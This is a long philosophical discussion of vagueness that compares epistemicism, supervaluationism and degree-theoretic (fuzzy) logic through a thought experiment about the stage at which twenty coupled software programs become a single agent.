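To find the cutoff, someone would have to know that stage 437 is an agent and that stage 436 is not. Both are among the forty stages at which nobody can know either way. This helps explain why the tolerance premise seems true, since we never knowingly come across a pair of neighbouring stages that violates it.

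The comparison with the tree is imperfect, because an engineer can know exactly which stage the programs have reached. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's case for margins fails when the relevant quantity is the same in all similar situations. If the programs at stage 440 are an agent, then presumably any collection joined in exactly that way would be one too, so no change in the programs could have made the engineer's belief about that stage false.

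As Dorr explains, Williamson instead locates the risk of error in the meaning of the word "agent". If people had used the word slightly differently, its cutoff would have been elsewhere, and the engineer could have made the same judgment in the same words and been wrong. The 20 stages then measure how far the cutoff could easily have moved. If it could easily have been anywhere from 417 to 457, the limits are the same as before: "the programs are an agent" is safe from error only from stage 457 up, and "the programs are not an agent" only up to stage 416.

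Wright objects that this may explain why we cannot pinpoint a cutoff, but not why we are ignorant throughout the borderline area. If people cannot tell whether the programs are an agent anywhere from stage 237 to stage 636, a margin of 20 stages on either side of the cutoff explains their ignorance at only a tenth of those stages. A margin of 200 would cover them all, but then the cutoff could easily have been 200 stages away, and small differences in use seem unlikely to move it that far. An epistemicist could reply that people are too cautious at many of these stages and could know more than they think. Wright also points to deliberate approximations such as "roughly six feet tall". It is hard to believe that "roughly half of their decisions" has exact upper and lower limits.

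### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Margins for error imply that you can know something without knowing that you know it. This conflicts with what philosophers call the KK principle, which many people assume: if you know something, you also know that you know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects the principle with the question of whether we are always in a position to know our own mental states.

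Suppose an engineer knows that stage 457 is an agent. She also understands margins for error, so she knows that anyone can know a stage is an agent only if the stage twenty below it is an agent too. If she knew that she knew stage 457 is an agent, she could work out, and so know, that stage 437 is an agent. But she can't know that, because stage 417 is not an agent. So she knows that stage 457 is an agent without knowing that she knows it.

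She cannot know that she knows the programs are an agent until stage 477, and each further level of knowledge requires another 20 stages. At stage 1,000 she can have at most 28 levels, because 437 + 28 × 20 is 997 and one more level would require a stage past the end of the series. At stage 0 she can have at most 21 levels of knowledge that the programs are not an agent. Epistemicists can use this to explain higher-order vagueness, because the unknowable stages end at 456 but someone at stage 457 cannot know that she is past them.

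Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that Williamson's argument against the KK principle is fallacious. He says margins for error apply to what someone learns from an inexact observation, not to everything she knows. On this view, what the engineer works out by reasoning need not obey the same margin. But Cohen is discussing perception, and in the coupling series the margin comes from the word "agent". If the cutoff had been 450, her conclusion about stage 437 would have been false, whether she reached it by looking or by reasoning.

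### What could put the cutoff at stage 437

Williamson answers that the way people use a word determines its meaning. Kennedy explains that two communities therefore could not mean different things by "agent" unless they used the word differently in some way. The cutoff might depend on every occasion on which speakers apply the word, withhold it or hesitate, and on what they would say about cases that never arise. These facts combine in a way too complex for anyone to survey. The complexity matters because if "agent" applied wherever at least half of competent speakers would use it, a large enough poll could reveal the cutoff.

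The obvious objection is that people use the word "agent" too inconsistently to fix a single stage as the cutoff. Some speakers would call the programs an agent at stage 400, others would wait until stage 600, and many would change their minds. Kennedy reports the complaint that "our use leaves not a line, but a smear". Williamson replies that hesitant use is compatible with a precise meaning, because we may recognise a property reliably only if we don't judge marginal cases. Similarly, a careful birdwatcher names only the birds she sees well, though the others also belong to a species.

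This reply removes a reason for thinking that there is no cutoff, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 437 and not 438. The principle that the same use always produces the same meaning doesn't explain this either, just as a rule that identical parcels cost the same to post doesn't set the price of any parcel. Williamson says that no theory of vagueness has a method for calculating meaning from use. This is fair, but his view requires use to pick out exactly one stage, and he has given no example of how it could.

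According to Dorr, he treats falsehood as the default when use is evenly balanced, so a word doesn't apply unless use does enough to make it apply. Stage 437 would then be the first at which use does enough. Dorr asks whether this default always breaks a tie. We might be related in the same way to two slightly different masses of rock that "Kilimanjaro" could refer to, and the default wouldn't settle which one the name refers to. "Agent" may avoid this problem because it isn't a name, but some exact amount of use would still have to count as enough.

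The cutoff could instead come from a boundary in nature. Kennedy gives the standard example of water. People might apply the word both to H2O and to XYZ, a liquid that looks the same but has a different composition. They would be wrong about XYZ, because "water" refers to a particular kind of stuff, whether or not its users can recognise it. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects a real division in the world and not just our interests. If agency is a natural kind, "agent" could also have a more precise meaning than our use suggests.

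Dennett's strategy of attributing beliefs and goals works for people, crows and companies. If being useful in explanation is enough to make something a natural kind, agency has a good claim to be one. But this usefulness increases gradually along the coupling series, so it doesn't supply a cutoff. Agents also lack the distinctive composition that water has, since they can consist of neurons, employees or software. They share a kind of organisation, which the engineers change by a thousandth at a time. Even "water" has borderline cases, since we can add mud to a glass of it a grain at a time, and we can't learn from chemistry when the glass stops containing water and starts containing mud.

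Kennedy points to another kind of natural division, at the ends of a scale. "Completely joined" applies only at stage 1,000, and "joined at all" applies from stage 1, so we can know both cutoffs. But "agent" doesn't seem to mean the same as either phrase.

A natural boundary would also undermine the epistemicist's explanation of our ignorance. Small shifts in how we use "water" don't change which liquid it refers to, and chemists could discover what that liquid is. If "agent" picked out a natural boundary in the same way, small shifts in use wouldn't move its cutoff, and scientists might one day find it. The word would be less vague than we thought. An epistemicist who believes that the cutoff must stay hidden therefore has to hold that use fixes it.

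### If small changes in use move the cutoff

This makes epistemicism depend on semantic plasticity, the idea that even tiny changes in use produce tiny shifts in meaning. In *Shifty semantics and slippery slopes*, Domosławski (2022) calls it the central component of the theory. He argues that large changes in use alter meaning, and any large change consists of many small ones. This shows only that some of the small changes must alter meaning.

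Plasticity causes trouble when we report what other people say. In *Semantic Plasticity*, Dorr and Hawthorne (2011) collect ordinary sentences such as "If Sally were here, she would say that salad is delicious". Suppose we say that if Sally were here, she would call the programs an agent. If she were here, people would use words slightly differently, and the cutoff for "agent" might be 438 instead of 437. She would then mean something slightly different by "agent" than we do, so our report would be false. Nearly every report of what someone would have said or believed seems open to the same objection.

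An epistemicist could reply that such reports require only a close match in meaning. They could also say that meanings change in jumps, so that many slightly different patterns of use share one cutoff. But if most small changes in use left the cutoff where it was, it would be harder to explain why nobody can know where it is.

Pelletier and Stainton raise a related worry about logic. If meanings are always shifting, a word's meaning might differ slightly between the premises of an argument and its conclusion. Epistemicists would then have saved classical logic but made it useless, because we could never be sure that an argument used its words consistently. This seems too pessimistic. If meaning depends on how a whole community uses a word over many years, it will hardly change during one argument. A shift of a stage or two would also make no difference to a conclusion about stage 900.

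### Choosing where to draw the line

People often settle borderline cases by making a decision. In *Sex, Vagueness, and the Olympics*, Daly discusses the International Olympic Committee's 2012 rule that an athlete's functional testosterone level could make her ineligible for women's events. The committee and its critics disagreed about the rule, but Daly says both assumed the criteria were a matter of choice. She argues that epistemicism misrepresents this practice because it treats vagueness as ignorance, and that it hinders moral reasoning about which criteria to choose.

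Her other example comes from the philosopher Scott Soames, who adapted it from the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart. A sign in a park bans vehicles, and the council must decide whether this includes skateboards. If "vehicle" already has a hidden cutoff, it seems the council should try to discover which side skateboards fall on, perhaps by polling English speakers. But lawmakers often use vague words so that later officials can decide new cases in light of what the law is for. The council should instead ask whether the ban is meant to reduce noise or to stop pedestrians from being crowded.

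Epistemicists can agree that the council should ignore the exact meaning of "vehicle", since nobody can know it, and consider the needs of people who use the park. Daly replies that epistemicism then explains little about how vague language works. That is a limitation, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who stipulates an answer to a borderline question changes the subject. If a competition authority decided to treat programs as one agent once they shared half of their decisions, it would create a legal category without answering the original question about stage 440.

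MacFarlane's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns ordinary conversation. Someone looking at a row of apples can ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", treating several as large. Both requests use the word correctly. The speakers rarely have an exact minimum size in mind, so their listeners cannot be trying to work out what it is. MacFarlane concludes that a hidden boundary would play no part in communication and that a theory of meaning should not include one.

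He accepts that we can use a boundary without knowing where it is. We understand "taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing the building's height, and we could understand "tall" the same way if it had one fixed threshold. He objects to thresholds that vary with each conversation when nobody has chosen them. How far this objection applies to "agent" depends on how freely speakers can adjust the word. They seem to have less freedom than with "large", since calling two rival shopkeepers one agent would surprise most listeners. But they have some freedom in the middle of the coupling series, where the epistemicist most needs a fixed cutoff.

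### Epistemicism without a single border

Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps bivalence but rejects sharp borders. He compares the set of things a vague word applies to with wallpaper that fades from black to white. The middle looks grey from a distance, but up close every point is either black or white. He thinks the true and false cases of a vague word are mixed in the same way in the borderline region, with more true ones towards one end. Applying the word there is like throwing a dart at the grey part of the wall. There is a fact about which colour the dart will hit, but no way to know it in advance.

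Watson can also keep a form of tolerance. Williamson treats tolerance as an illusion produced by our habit of ignoring small changes. Watson thinks our intuitions support only a generic claim, such as "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast". Like "dogs bark", this can be true despite exceptions, so it doesn't generate the paradox.

On this view, bivalence guarantees a first stage at which the programs are an agent, but not that they are an agent at every later stage. They might be an agent at stage 437, not at stages 438 and 439, and an agent again at stage 440. To rule this out, an epistemicist also has to assume that coupling the programs more tightly never stops them from being an agent.

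Giving up this assumption means accepting that moving one more kind of decision to the common record would sometimes destroy an agent, even though nothing else had changed. Watson notes that a man can be bald while another with fewer hairs is not, because the arrangement of the hair matters too. But only one thing varies in the coupling series. His model also works best when cases form a continuum, with further cases between any two. The coupling series has separate stages, so it still has a first agent stage. To remove it, the engineers would have to vary something continuous, such as the share of each day that the record is switched on.

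Watson says that use determines meaning in a chaotic way, and he imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers who consider every possible use of a vague word. A statement is false if they agree that it is false, and true otherwise. The rule needs more work, because the jurors might fail to agree that "stage 440 is an agent" is false and fail to agree that "stage 440 is not an agent" is false. Both statements would then be true, which is a contradiction.

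### What an epistemicist should believe about stage 440

If the first agent stage is 437, the programs at stage 440 are an agent, but an engineer who works with them cannot know this. She should believe that they either are or are not an agent and suspend judgment about which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of someone who learns that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy". He should then be less confident that it is seaworthy, because he has less reason to believe it.

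Someone can suspend judgment and still have a degree of confidence. Suppose the engineer thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be at any of the hundred stages from 400 to 499. Forty-one of these are no higher than 440, so she should be 41 per cent confident that the programs at stage 440 are an agent. This figure reflects her evidence, and doesn't mean that the programs are 41 per cent of an agent or that the sentence is partly true. She can be certain that there is a first agent stage while giving each candidate a probability of one in a hundred.

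*Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr 2003) describes a rival to the epistemicist view of why we hesitate over borderline cases. We don't want to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we don't know. We also don't want to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but here it is natural to think that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no.

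An epistemicist will reply that the relevant facts include where the cutoff lies. The engineer may know everything about how the programs work without knowing how much coupling agency requires. Her uncertainty about stage 440 is like our uncertainty about life in the galaxy, except that no further investigation could reduce it. Someone who knew exactly how use fixes the meaning of "agent" could answer yes.

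## Supervaluationism and the range of acceptable cutoffs

Supervaluationists think that even someone who knew exactly how use fixes meaning could not say whether the programs at stage 440 are an agent, because the meaning of "agent" is incomplete. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) illustrates this with an invented word. Suppose we stipulate only that a whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. No rule covers 14, so someone who wonders whether 14 is nice isn't missing a fact about the number or the word. On this view the indeterminacy lies in the word, though some philosophers think a group itself could be indeterminate.

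### Truth on every acceptable cutoff

Precisifications are the acceptable ways of making a vague word fully precise. Fine holds that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. He calls this a principle of non-pedantry, because a sentence can be true as long as its truth "does not turn upon what one means".

Suppose that every stage from 301 to 700 is an acceptable cutoff for "agent" in the coupling series. This gives 400 precisifications. The programs are not an agent on any of them from stage 0 to stage 300, and are an agent on all of them from stage 700 up. The 399 stages in between are borderline. At stage 500, for example, the programs are an agent on the 200 cutoffs from 301 to 500 but not on the 200 from 501 to 700.

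| Sentence | Cutoffs on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 800 is an agent | All | True |
| Stage 500 is an agent | 301 to 500 | Neither |
| Stage 500 is an agent or it is not | All | True |
| If stage 500 is an agent, so is stage 501 | All | True |
| If stage 501 is an agent, so is stage 500 | All except 501 | Neither |
| Stage 437 is the first agent | Only 437 | Neither |
| Some stage is the first agent | All | True |

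The third sentence is true even though neither half is true. Supervaluationists therefore keep the law of excluded middle, which says that "P or not P" is always true, but give up bivalence, which says that every statement is either true or false.

The tolerance premise is false because it fails at some step on every acceptable cutoff. But none of the thousand steps it covers is false. Six hundred are true, and each of the other four hundred fails on only one cutoff. The lack of a false step helps to explain why the premise is tempting. Fine adds that we may resist a cutoff because its location would be arbitrary, but that arbitrariness has nothing to do with vagueness. For example, some straw breaks the camel's back, and it is equally arbitrary which one does.

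### What makes a cutoff acceptable

An acceptable precisification must get the clear cases right, so it can't exclude stage 1,000 from "agent" or include stage 0. It must also preserve the logical links between borderline sentences, which Fine calls penumbral connections. Some of these links hold between different cases of one word. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs. Likewise, if the programs are an agent at one stage, they are still an agent at later stages, when the engineers have joined them more tightly. This rules out a precisification on which the programs are an agent only at even-numbered stages.

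Sharpenings must also respect links between different words. An agent has goals, so anyone who sharpens "agent" to include stage 450 must sharpen "has goals" to include it too. The sentence "At stage 500 the programs are an agent with no goals" is therefore false, even if it is borderline whether they are an agent and borderline whether they have goals.

Fine uses such links to argue against treating "indefinite" as a third truth value. A blob of paint on the border between pink and red may also be borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is then indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. Each sentence joins two indefinite sentences with "and", so no rule based only on the truth values of the parts can give both results. Supervaluationists get both by sharpening the words together.

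It is harder to say how far the acceptable range extends. Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) was the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. According to Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"*, Keefe says little about what makes a precisification acceptable, except that it must respect these links and that acceptability is itself vague. One of her complaints against epistemicists is that they have no theory of how use gives a word its exact cutoff. Weatherson points out that supervaluationists have hardly any theory of how use gives a word its range of acceptable cutoffs, which weakens her complaint.

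### The word "determinately"

Fine adds the operator "determinately" to the language. "Determinately P" is true if P is true on every acceptable precisification, and false otherwise. So "stage 500 is determinately an agent" and "stage 500 is determinately not an agent" are both false.

Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, discusses David Sanford's older objection that we can't learn how a vague language works by examining precise ones, because having borderline cases is part of the meaning of "small", and every precise version of the word loses this feature. One reply is that a precisification need not preserve everything about a word. Borderline cases show up only when we compare precisifications, which the "determinately" operator lets us do.

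Williamson used the principle that "P" is true if and only if P to argue that nobody can consistently call a borderline sentence neither true nor false. Supervaluationists deny that this principle always holds. Let P be "stage 500 is an agent". On a cutoff of 400, P holds, but "'P' is true" does not, because P fails on other acceptable cutoffs. Keefe accepts a weaker principle, that we can infer P from "'P' is true" and vice versa. The dispute is partly about what "true" means. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) distinguishes a weak sense, in which calling P true amounts to asserting P, from a strong sense, in which it means that P is determinately the case. Williamson's principle holds for the weak sense, and supervaluationists can call a borderline sentence neither true nor false only in the strong sense.

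Field worries that the explanation is circular. An acceptable precisification of "agent" has to include everything that is determinately an agent and exclude everything that determinately isn't. If "determinately" means "on every acceptable precisification", we have explained each term by the other. Field doesn't think this is fatal, because we can't define "not" in simpler terms either, yet we understand it. But he thinks we still need an account of how "determinately" works in our thinking, and he looks for one in what we should believe about borderline cases.

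### When the criteria can be weighted differently

The coupling series varies only one feature, but agency may depend on several that people can weigh differently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Arthur Burks called this combination vagueness.

Suppose a group's agency depends on whether its members share goals, pool information and correct one another's errors. We score each feature out of 10, take a weighted average, and count the group as an agent if the result is at least 6. Any weighting is acceptable if it gives each feature at least 20 per cent of the total, so the most lopsided weightings give one feature 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each.

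| Group | Goals | Information | Correction | Goals at 60% | Information at 60% | Correction at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping company | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Relief charities | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Fishing crews | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Station crowd | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The company is an agent on every acceptable weighting, while the crowd is not an agent on any. The charities work for the same cause but don't share their files, so they are an agent only if shared goals count for a lot. The fishing crews are rivals but pool their data on where the fish are, so they are an agent only if shared information counts for a lot. The charities and the crews are therefore borderline cases, even though the threshold of 6 is sharp.

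In the coupling series, each stage is at least as close to being an agent as the stages before it. The charities and the crews can't be ordered this way, because the charities score higher on some weightings and the crews on others. It is still false that both are agents, because their scores would have to add up to at least 12 and never add up to more than 11.6. Also, if the charities are an agent, so is a second set of charities that shares more information but is otherwise the same.

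Field describes a historical case with the same structure. Before Newton, people did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight, and they used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the surface of the earth, where more mass means more weight. Suppose a rock on the moon has more mass but less weight than a rock on earth. The earlier use of "heavier" does not settle which rock is heavier. A rock with both more mass and more weight than another is determinately heavier. "Agent" could be vague for the same reason. The people and companies we usually call agents tend to have shared goals, pooled information and some way of correcting mistakes, so speakers have had little need to decide how much each of these features matters.

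### Counting agents

At stage 500, each of the twenty programs is determinately an agent, and the group is a borderline case. The group counts as an agent on cutoffs from 301 to 500, which gives 21 agents, but not on cutoffs from 501 to 700, which gives 20. "There are 20 or 21 agents" is therefore true, although "there are 20" and "there are 21" are each neither true nor false. "There are at least 20" is true. "There are 22" is false, and so is "there are twenty and a half", since every acceptable cutoff gives a whole number. Whether conscious subjects can be counted in this way is a separate question.

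Links between borderline cases can rule out an intermediate total. Suppose a second retailer's twenty programs are also at stage 500 and joined in exactly the same way. There are then 40 programs, each clearly an agent, and two borderline groups. Any acceptable cutoff that makes one group an agent makes the other an agent too, so the total is 40 or 42, and "there are 41 agents" is false. Someone who knew only that there were 40 clear agents and two borderline ones would probably have thought 41 was possible.

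If the programs instead stop being agents exactly when the group becomes an agent, they are borderline too, and the number of agents at stage 500 is either 20 or 1.

### A first stage, but no particular one

Supervaluationists avoid the paradox by accepting the sentence "some stage is the first agent." Epistemicists accept the same sentence, and most people found it incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the complaint as one about honesty. Supervaluationists assert that there is a first stage and then, when pressed, add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold.

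A supervaluationist can explain the difference by where "determinately" goes in the sentence. Every precisification has a first agent, so it is determinate that some stage is the first agent. But no single stage is first on every precisification, so no stage is determinately the first. Similarly, a shop that promises to deliver a sofa on some day next week owes the customer a delivery that week, but not on any particular day.

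Fine compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank or he did not". This is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a place that keeps money. Each half of the sentence is true on one meaning and false on the other, so we can't call either half simply true or simply false. If an ambiguous sentence can be true as a whole without either half being true, it is hard to see why a vague sentence should be different.

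These replies show that the view is coherent, but not that it captures what people find incredible about the first stage. A supervaluationist has to say that people who reject "some stage is the first agent" are really thinking of the false sentence "some stage is determinately the first agent". That may be right, since asserting that there is a first stage usually suggests that an informed person could point to it. But many people would still reject the weaker sentence after hearing the difference explained, and supervaluationism implies that they are wrong.

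### Rules of inference that fail

Fine's theory preserves all the truths of classical logic, but some familiar rules of inference fail once the language contains "determinately". They fail because a valid argument is usually defined as one that never leads from truth to something untrue. If truth means truth on every precisification, the argument from "stage 500 is an agent" to "stage 500 is determinately an agent" is valid, because whenever the first is true on every precisification, so is the second.

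Proof by cases then goes wrong. Suppose we reason as follows:

1. Stage 500 is an agent or it is not.
2. If it is an agent, it follows that it is determinately an agent.
3. If it is not an agent, it follows that it is determinately not an agent.
4. Therefore, it is determinately an agent or determinately not an agent.

The first line is true and each of the next two describes a valid step, but the conclusion is false. If supervaluationists accepted proof by cases without restriction, they could prove that there are no borderline cases. Three other rules fail for similar reasons. Contraposition would let us argue from "stage 500 is not determinately an agent", which is true, to "stage 500 is not an agent", which is not true. Conditional proof would give us "if stage 500 is an agent, it is determinately an agent", which is false on a cutoff of 400. Proof by contradiction would give us "stage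 500 is not both an agent and not determinately an agent", which is also false on that cutoff.

Keefe replaces each rule with a weaker one. If B follows from A, for instance, she lets us conclude only "if determinately A, then B". Weatherson objects that her rules are too weak. We would normally prove "if P, then P" by applying conditional proof to the fact that P follows from P. With Keefe's version we get only "if determinately P, then P". Keefe could keep the old rules for arguments that don't contain "determinately", but Varzi doubts that this would work and finds the result ugly.

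Varzi prefers to change the definition of validity so that an argument is valid if, on each precisification, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The step from "stage 500 is an agent" to "stage 500 is determinately an agent" is then invalid, because on a cutoff of 400 the premise is true and the conclusion false. All four classical rules remain valid. Williamson complains that this definition makes no use of truth on every precisification, which was supposed to be what truth is. Varzi answers that we often want to reason from premises that lack a truth value, as when someone says, "I'm not sure whether this one counts as small, but if it does, so does that one." This seems a good reason. Both definitions count the same single-conclusion arguments as valid when "determinately" doesn't appear in them, so the solution to the sorites doesn't depend on which one we choose.

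### Where the borderline cases begin

The limits of 301 and 700 look as arbitrary as any single cutoff. People who cannot believe in a sharp line between agents and non-agents are unlikely to accept two sharp lines around the borderline cases.

Fine and Keefe both reply that the range is itself vague. Suppose the acceptable ranges of cutoffs are 321 to 680, 301 to 700 and 281 to 720. The programs at stage 690 are determinately an agent on the narrowest range but not on the other two, so it is indeterminate whether stage 690 is borderline. To avoid a new sharp line at stage 720, Fine treats the set of acceptable ranges as vague too, and does the same at every level of an endless hierarchy of precisifications, sets of precisifications, sets of those sets, and so on.

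Weatherson thinks this misses the point, because on each way of making "acceptable" precise, there is exactly one set of acceptable precisifications. By Keefe's own standard, it is therefore true that there is exactly one such set, and every sentence is either true on all its members or not. Keefe could say that no particular set is determinately the right one, just as no particular stage is determinately the first agent. Her answer to higher-order vagueness would then depend on her answer about the first stage, so anyone who found that answer evasive will object to this one for the same reason.

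A proof due to Delia Graff Fara, which Varzi sets out, is more worrying, because it leads to a contradiction. It assumes that there is no sharp line at any level. If one stage is determinately an agent, the stage before it isn't determinately a non-agent. If one stage is determinately determinately an agent, the stage before it isn't determinately not determinately an agent, and so on. The proof also uses the step from P to "determinately P". In the coupling series it runs like this:

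1. Stage 0 is not an agent, so it is determinately not an agent.
2. There is no sharp line, so stage 1 is not determinately an agent.
3. So it is determinately the case that stage 1 is not determinately an agent.
4. There is no sharp line at the next level either, so stage 2 is not determinately determinately an agent.

After a thousand rounds, we conclude that "stage 1,000 is an agent" is not true when we put "determinately" in front of it a thousand times. But stage 1,000 is an agent, so applying the step from P to "determinately P" a thousand times shows that the claim with a thousand "determinately"s is true.

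On Varzi's definition of validity, the step from P to "determinately P" fails, and the proof fails with it. But the same contradiction follows without that step if we assume that stage 0 and stage 1,000 are clear cases at every level, and that it is equally clear at every level that there are no sharp lines. A supervaluationist therefore has to either allow a sharp line at some high level or admit that the ends of the series are not clear at every level. Giving up clarity at the thousandth level is a minor concession, since nobody has a firm opinion about it, but it means that the structure Fine describes can't remove every sharp line and also leave the ends of the series perfectly clear.

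Fine later abandoned supervaluationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and never to a single case. Someone who goes through the coupling series has to suspend judgment somewhere, but no particular stage requires it. Fine also rejects the claim that each stage either is or is not an agent when it is made about all the stages together, because it then implies a cutoff, but he doesn't allow anyone to deny it of a single stage. Williamson objects that the resulting logic gives up too many harmless inferences.

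### What to believe about stage 500

An engineer who accepts epistemicism and thinks that all 400 cutoffs are equally likely should be 50 per cent confident that stage 500 is an agent. Field thinks this is the wrong attitude to a question that has no determinate answer. We can sensibly estimate how likely a claim about the interior of a black hole is to be true, even if nobody can ever check it, but he thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether a moderately wealthy man is rich.

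On Field's account, our confidence in P should equal the probability that P is determinately the case. Suppose the engineer doesn't know which stage the programs have reached. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they are determinately an agent, a 20 per cent chance that they are determinately not one, and a 50 per cent chance that they are borderline. She should then be 30 per cent confident that they are an agent and 20 per cent confident that they are not. The remaining 50 per cent is the degree to which she regards the question as indeterminate. If she learns that they are at stage 500, her confidence in each answer should fall to zero, though she remains certain that they either are or are not an agent.

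Ordinary probabilities don't behave like this, but the advice makes sense if truth means truth on every precisification. A ticket that pays £100 if it is true that stage 500 is an agent will never pay, and neither will one that pays £100 if it is true that stage 500 isn't an agent, so an informed buyer would give nothing for either. A third ticket, which pays £100 if it is true that stage 500 either is or isn't an agent, is worth the full £100.

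Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, call this position rejectionism and show that it is hard to avoid. They start from a principle that seems harmless: if you are certain of something, you should be certain that it is determinately so. If you learned that the group is an agent, you would therefore be certain that it is determinately an agent. By the usual rules for updating beliefs, your current confidence that it is determinately an agent must then be at least as high as your current confidence that it is an agent. If you are sure that the group is borderline, you have zero confidence that it is determinately an agent, so you must also have zero confidence that it is an agent.

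Santorio and Williams nevertheless find the conclusion implausible as a general rule. Someone who thinks the future is indeterminate can still be fairly confident of catching a train this afternoon. One way to avoid the conclusion is to say that nobody can learn that a borderline group is an agent without also learning that it is determinately one, which blocks the step about learning. Another is to change the rules for updating beliefs. Santorio and Williams also report that when they asked philosophers who believe in truth-value gaps whether they accept rejectionism, most resisted the suggestion.

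Whether a supervaluationist can allow the engineer any confidence that stage 500 is an agent depends partly on how he defines validity. Nobody should be more confident of a premise than of something that follows from it. On the usual definition, "stage 500 is determinately an agent" follows from "stage 500 is an agent". The engineer knows that stage 500 isn't determinately an agent, so she should have no confidence that it is an agent. On Varzi's definition, the inference is invalid, and she is free to be 50 per cent confident that stage 500 is an agent.

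Field's advice is more convincing for stage 500 than for the train. The traveller has to decide whether to leave the house, and by this evening she will know whether she caught the train. But no later event will settle whether the programs at stage 500 were an agent, and the engineer can predict everything they will do without taking a view on that question.

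## Degrees of truth and degrees of agency

If we ask the engineer whether the programs at stage 500 are an agent, she may answer "to some extent". She could mean that the programs have a moderate degree of agency, that is, a moderate amount of whatever makes a group an agent, such as shared decisions. She could also mean that the sentence "the programs are an agent" has a degree of truth, so that it is partly true. Either claim can be right when the other is wrong.

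A feature that comes in degrees can underlie either a sharp word or a vague one. If a workshop calls a metal rod "bent" whenever it has any curvature, the word has a sharp boundary there, even though curvature comes in degrees. A rod with a forty-degree bend is more bent than one with a two-degree bend, but "this rod is bent" is completely true of both. Height also comes in degrees, but "tall" is vague.

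The same goes for the coupling series. Suppose again that the acceptable cutoffs run from stage 301 to stage 700. The programs share more decisions at stage 900 than at stage 800, which gives them a higher degree of agency by that measure, but "the programs are an agent" is simply true at both stages. Degree theorists also claim that the sentence is partly true at the borderline stages.

### Calculating with partial truth

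Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published a logic with many truth values in 1930. It now belongs to a family of systems known as fuzzy logic, after the fuzzy sets that Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. Sentences can take any value from 0, for completely false, to 1, for completely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the rules for compound sentences. If P has the value *x* and Q has the value *y*, they are:

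| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| Not P | 1 − *x* |
| P and Q | The smaller of *x* and *y* |
| P or Q | The larger of *x* and *y* |
| If P, then Q | 1 if *y* is at least *x*; otherwise 1 − *x* + *y* |

The last rule means that a conditional loses only as much truth as there is between its first part and its second.

The simplest choice is to give A(*k*), the sentence that the programs at stage *k* are an agent, the value *k*/1,000. A more realistic choice might stay at 0 up to stage 300 and reach 1 at stage 700, which would make the steps in between slightly larger. With the simple choice, "if A(500), then A(499)" has the value 1 − 0.5 + 0.499, which is 0.999. Every other such conditional has the same value, because neighbouring stages always differ by 0.001. In fuzzy logic a sentence about every case is only as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise also has the value 0.999.

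We get from a nearly true premise to a false conclusion by using the premise a thousand times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one treatment on which an inference is sound if its conclusion is at least as true as the "strong conjunction" of its premises. If two premises have the values *x* and *y*, their strong conjunction has the value *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A(1000) has the value 1 and the first step has the value 0.999, so A(999) can be as low as 1 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.999. A(998) can then be as low as 0.998. After a thousand steps the lowest possible value is 0, which is the value of A(0).

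This explains why the tolerance premise is tempting. It is almost completely true, and someone who uses it once or twice will hardly go wrong. Supervaluationists, by contrast, have to call it false.

### Fine's objection in numbers

At stage 500 the programs share every decision they share at stage 400, and a hundred more. "Stage 400 is an agent and stage 500 is not" should therefore be plainly false. But "stage 400 is an agent" has the value 0.4 and "stage 500 is not an agent" has the value 0.5, so the rule for "and" gives the whole sentence the lower value, 0.4, which makes it as true as "stage 400 is an agent".

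Fine raised this objection against a third truth value, using the example of a blob of paint on the border of pink and red, and extended it to degrees of truth. He also applied it to sentences with "all". Suppose several people claim a throne and each is a borderline case of "the rightful monarch". "All the claimants are the rightful monarch" is false, because there can be only one. But if each claim has the value 0.5, the fuzzy rule gives that sentence 0.5 too.

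A fuzzy logician could instead use strong conjunction for "and", which adds the two degrees of truth and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. The sentence about stages 400 and 500 then correctly gets 0, because 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 is negative. But "stage 500 is an agent and stage 500 is an agent" also gets 0, although it only repeats a half-true sentence.

No other rule of this kind can solve the problem. That repetition and the contradiction "stage 500 is an agent and stage 500 is not an agent" both join two sentences with the value 0.5, so a rule that depends only on the values of the parts must give them the same value. Most people would want 0.5 for the repetition and 0 for the contradiction. A defender could say that the English word "and" follows different rules on different occasions, or that a half-true contradiction is acceptable, since people do say that a borderline man "is and isn't" tall.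 The second reply has some appeal for stage 500, but it doesn't help with the original sentence, because nobody is tempted to say that the looser group is an agent and the tighter one isn't.

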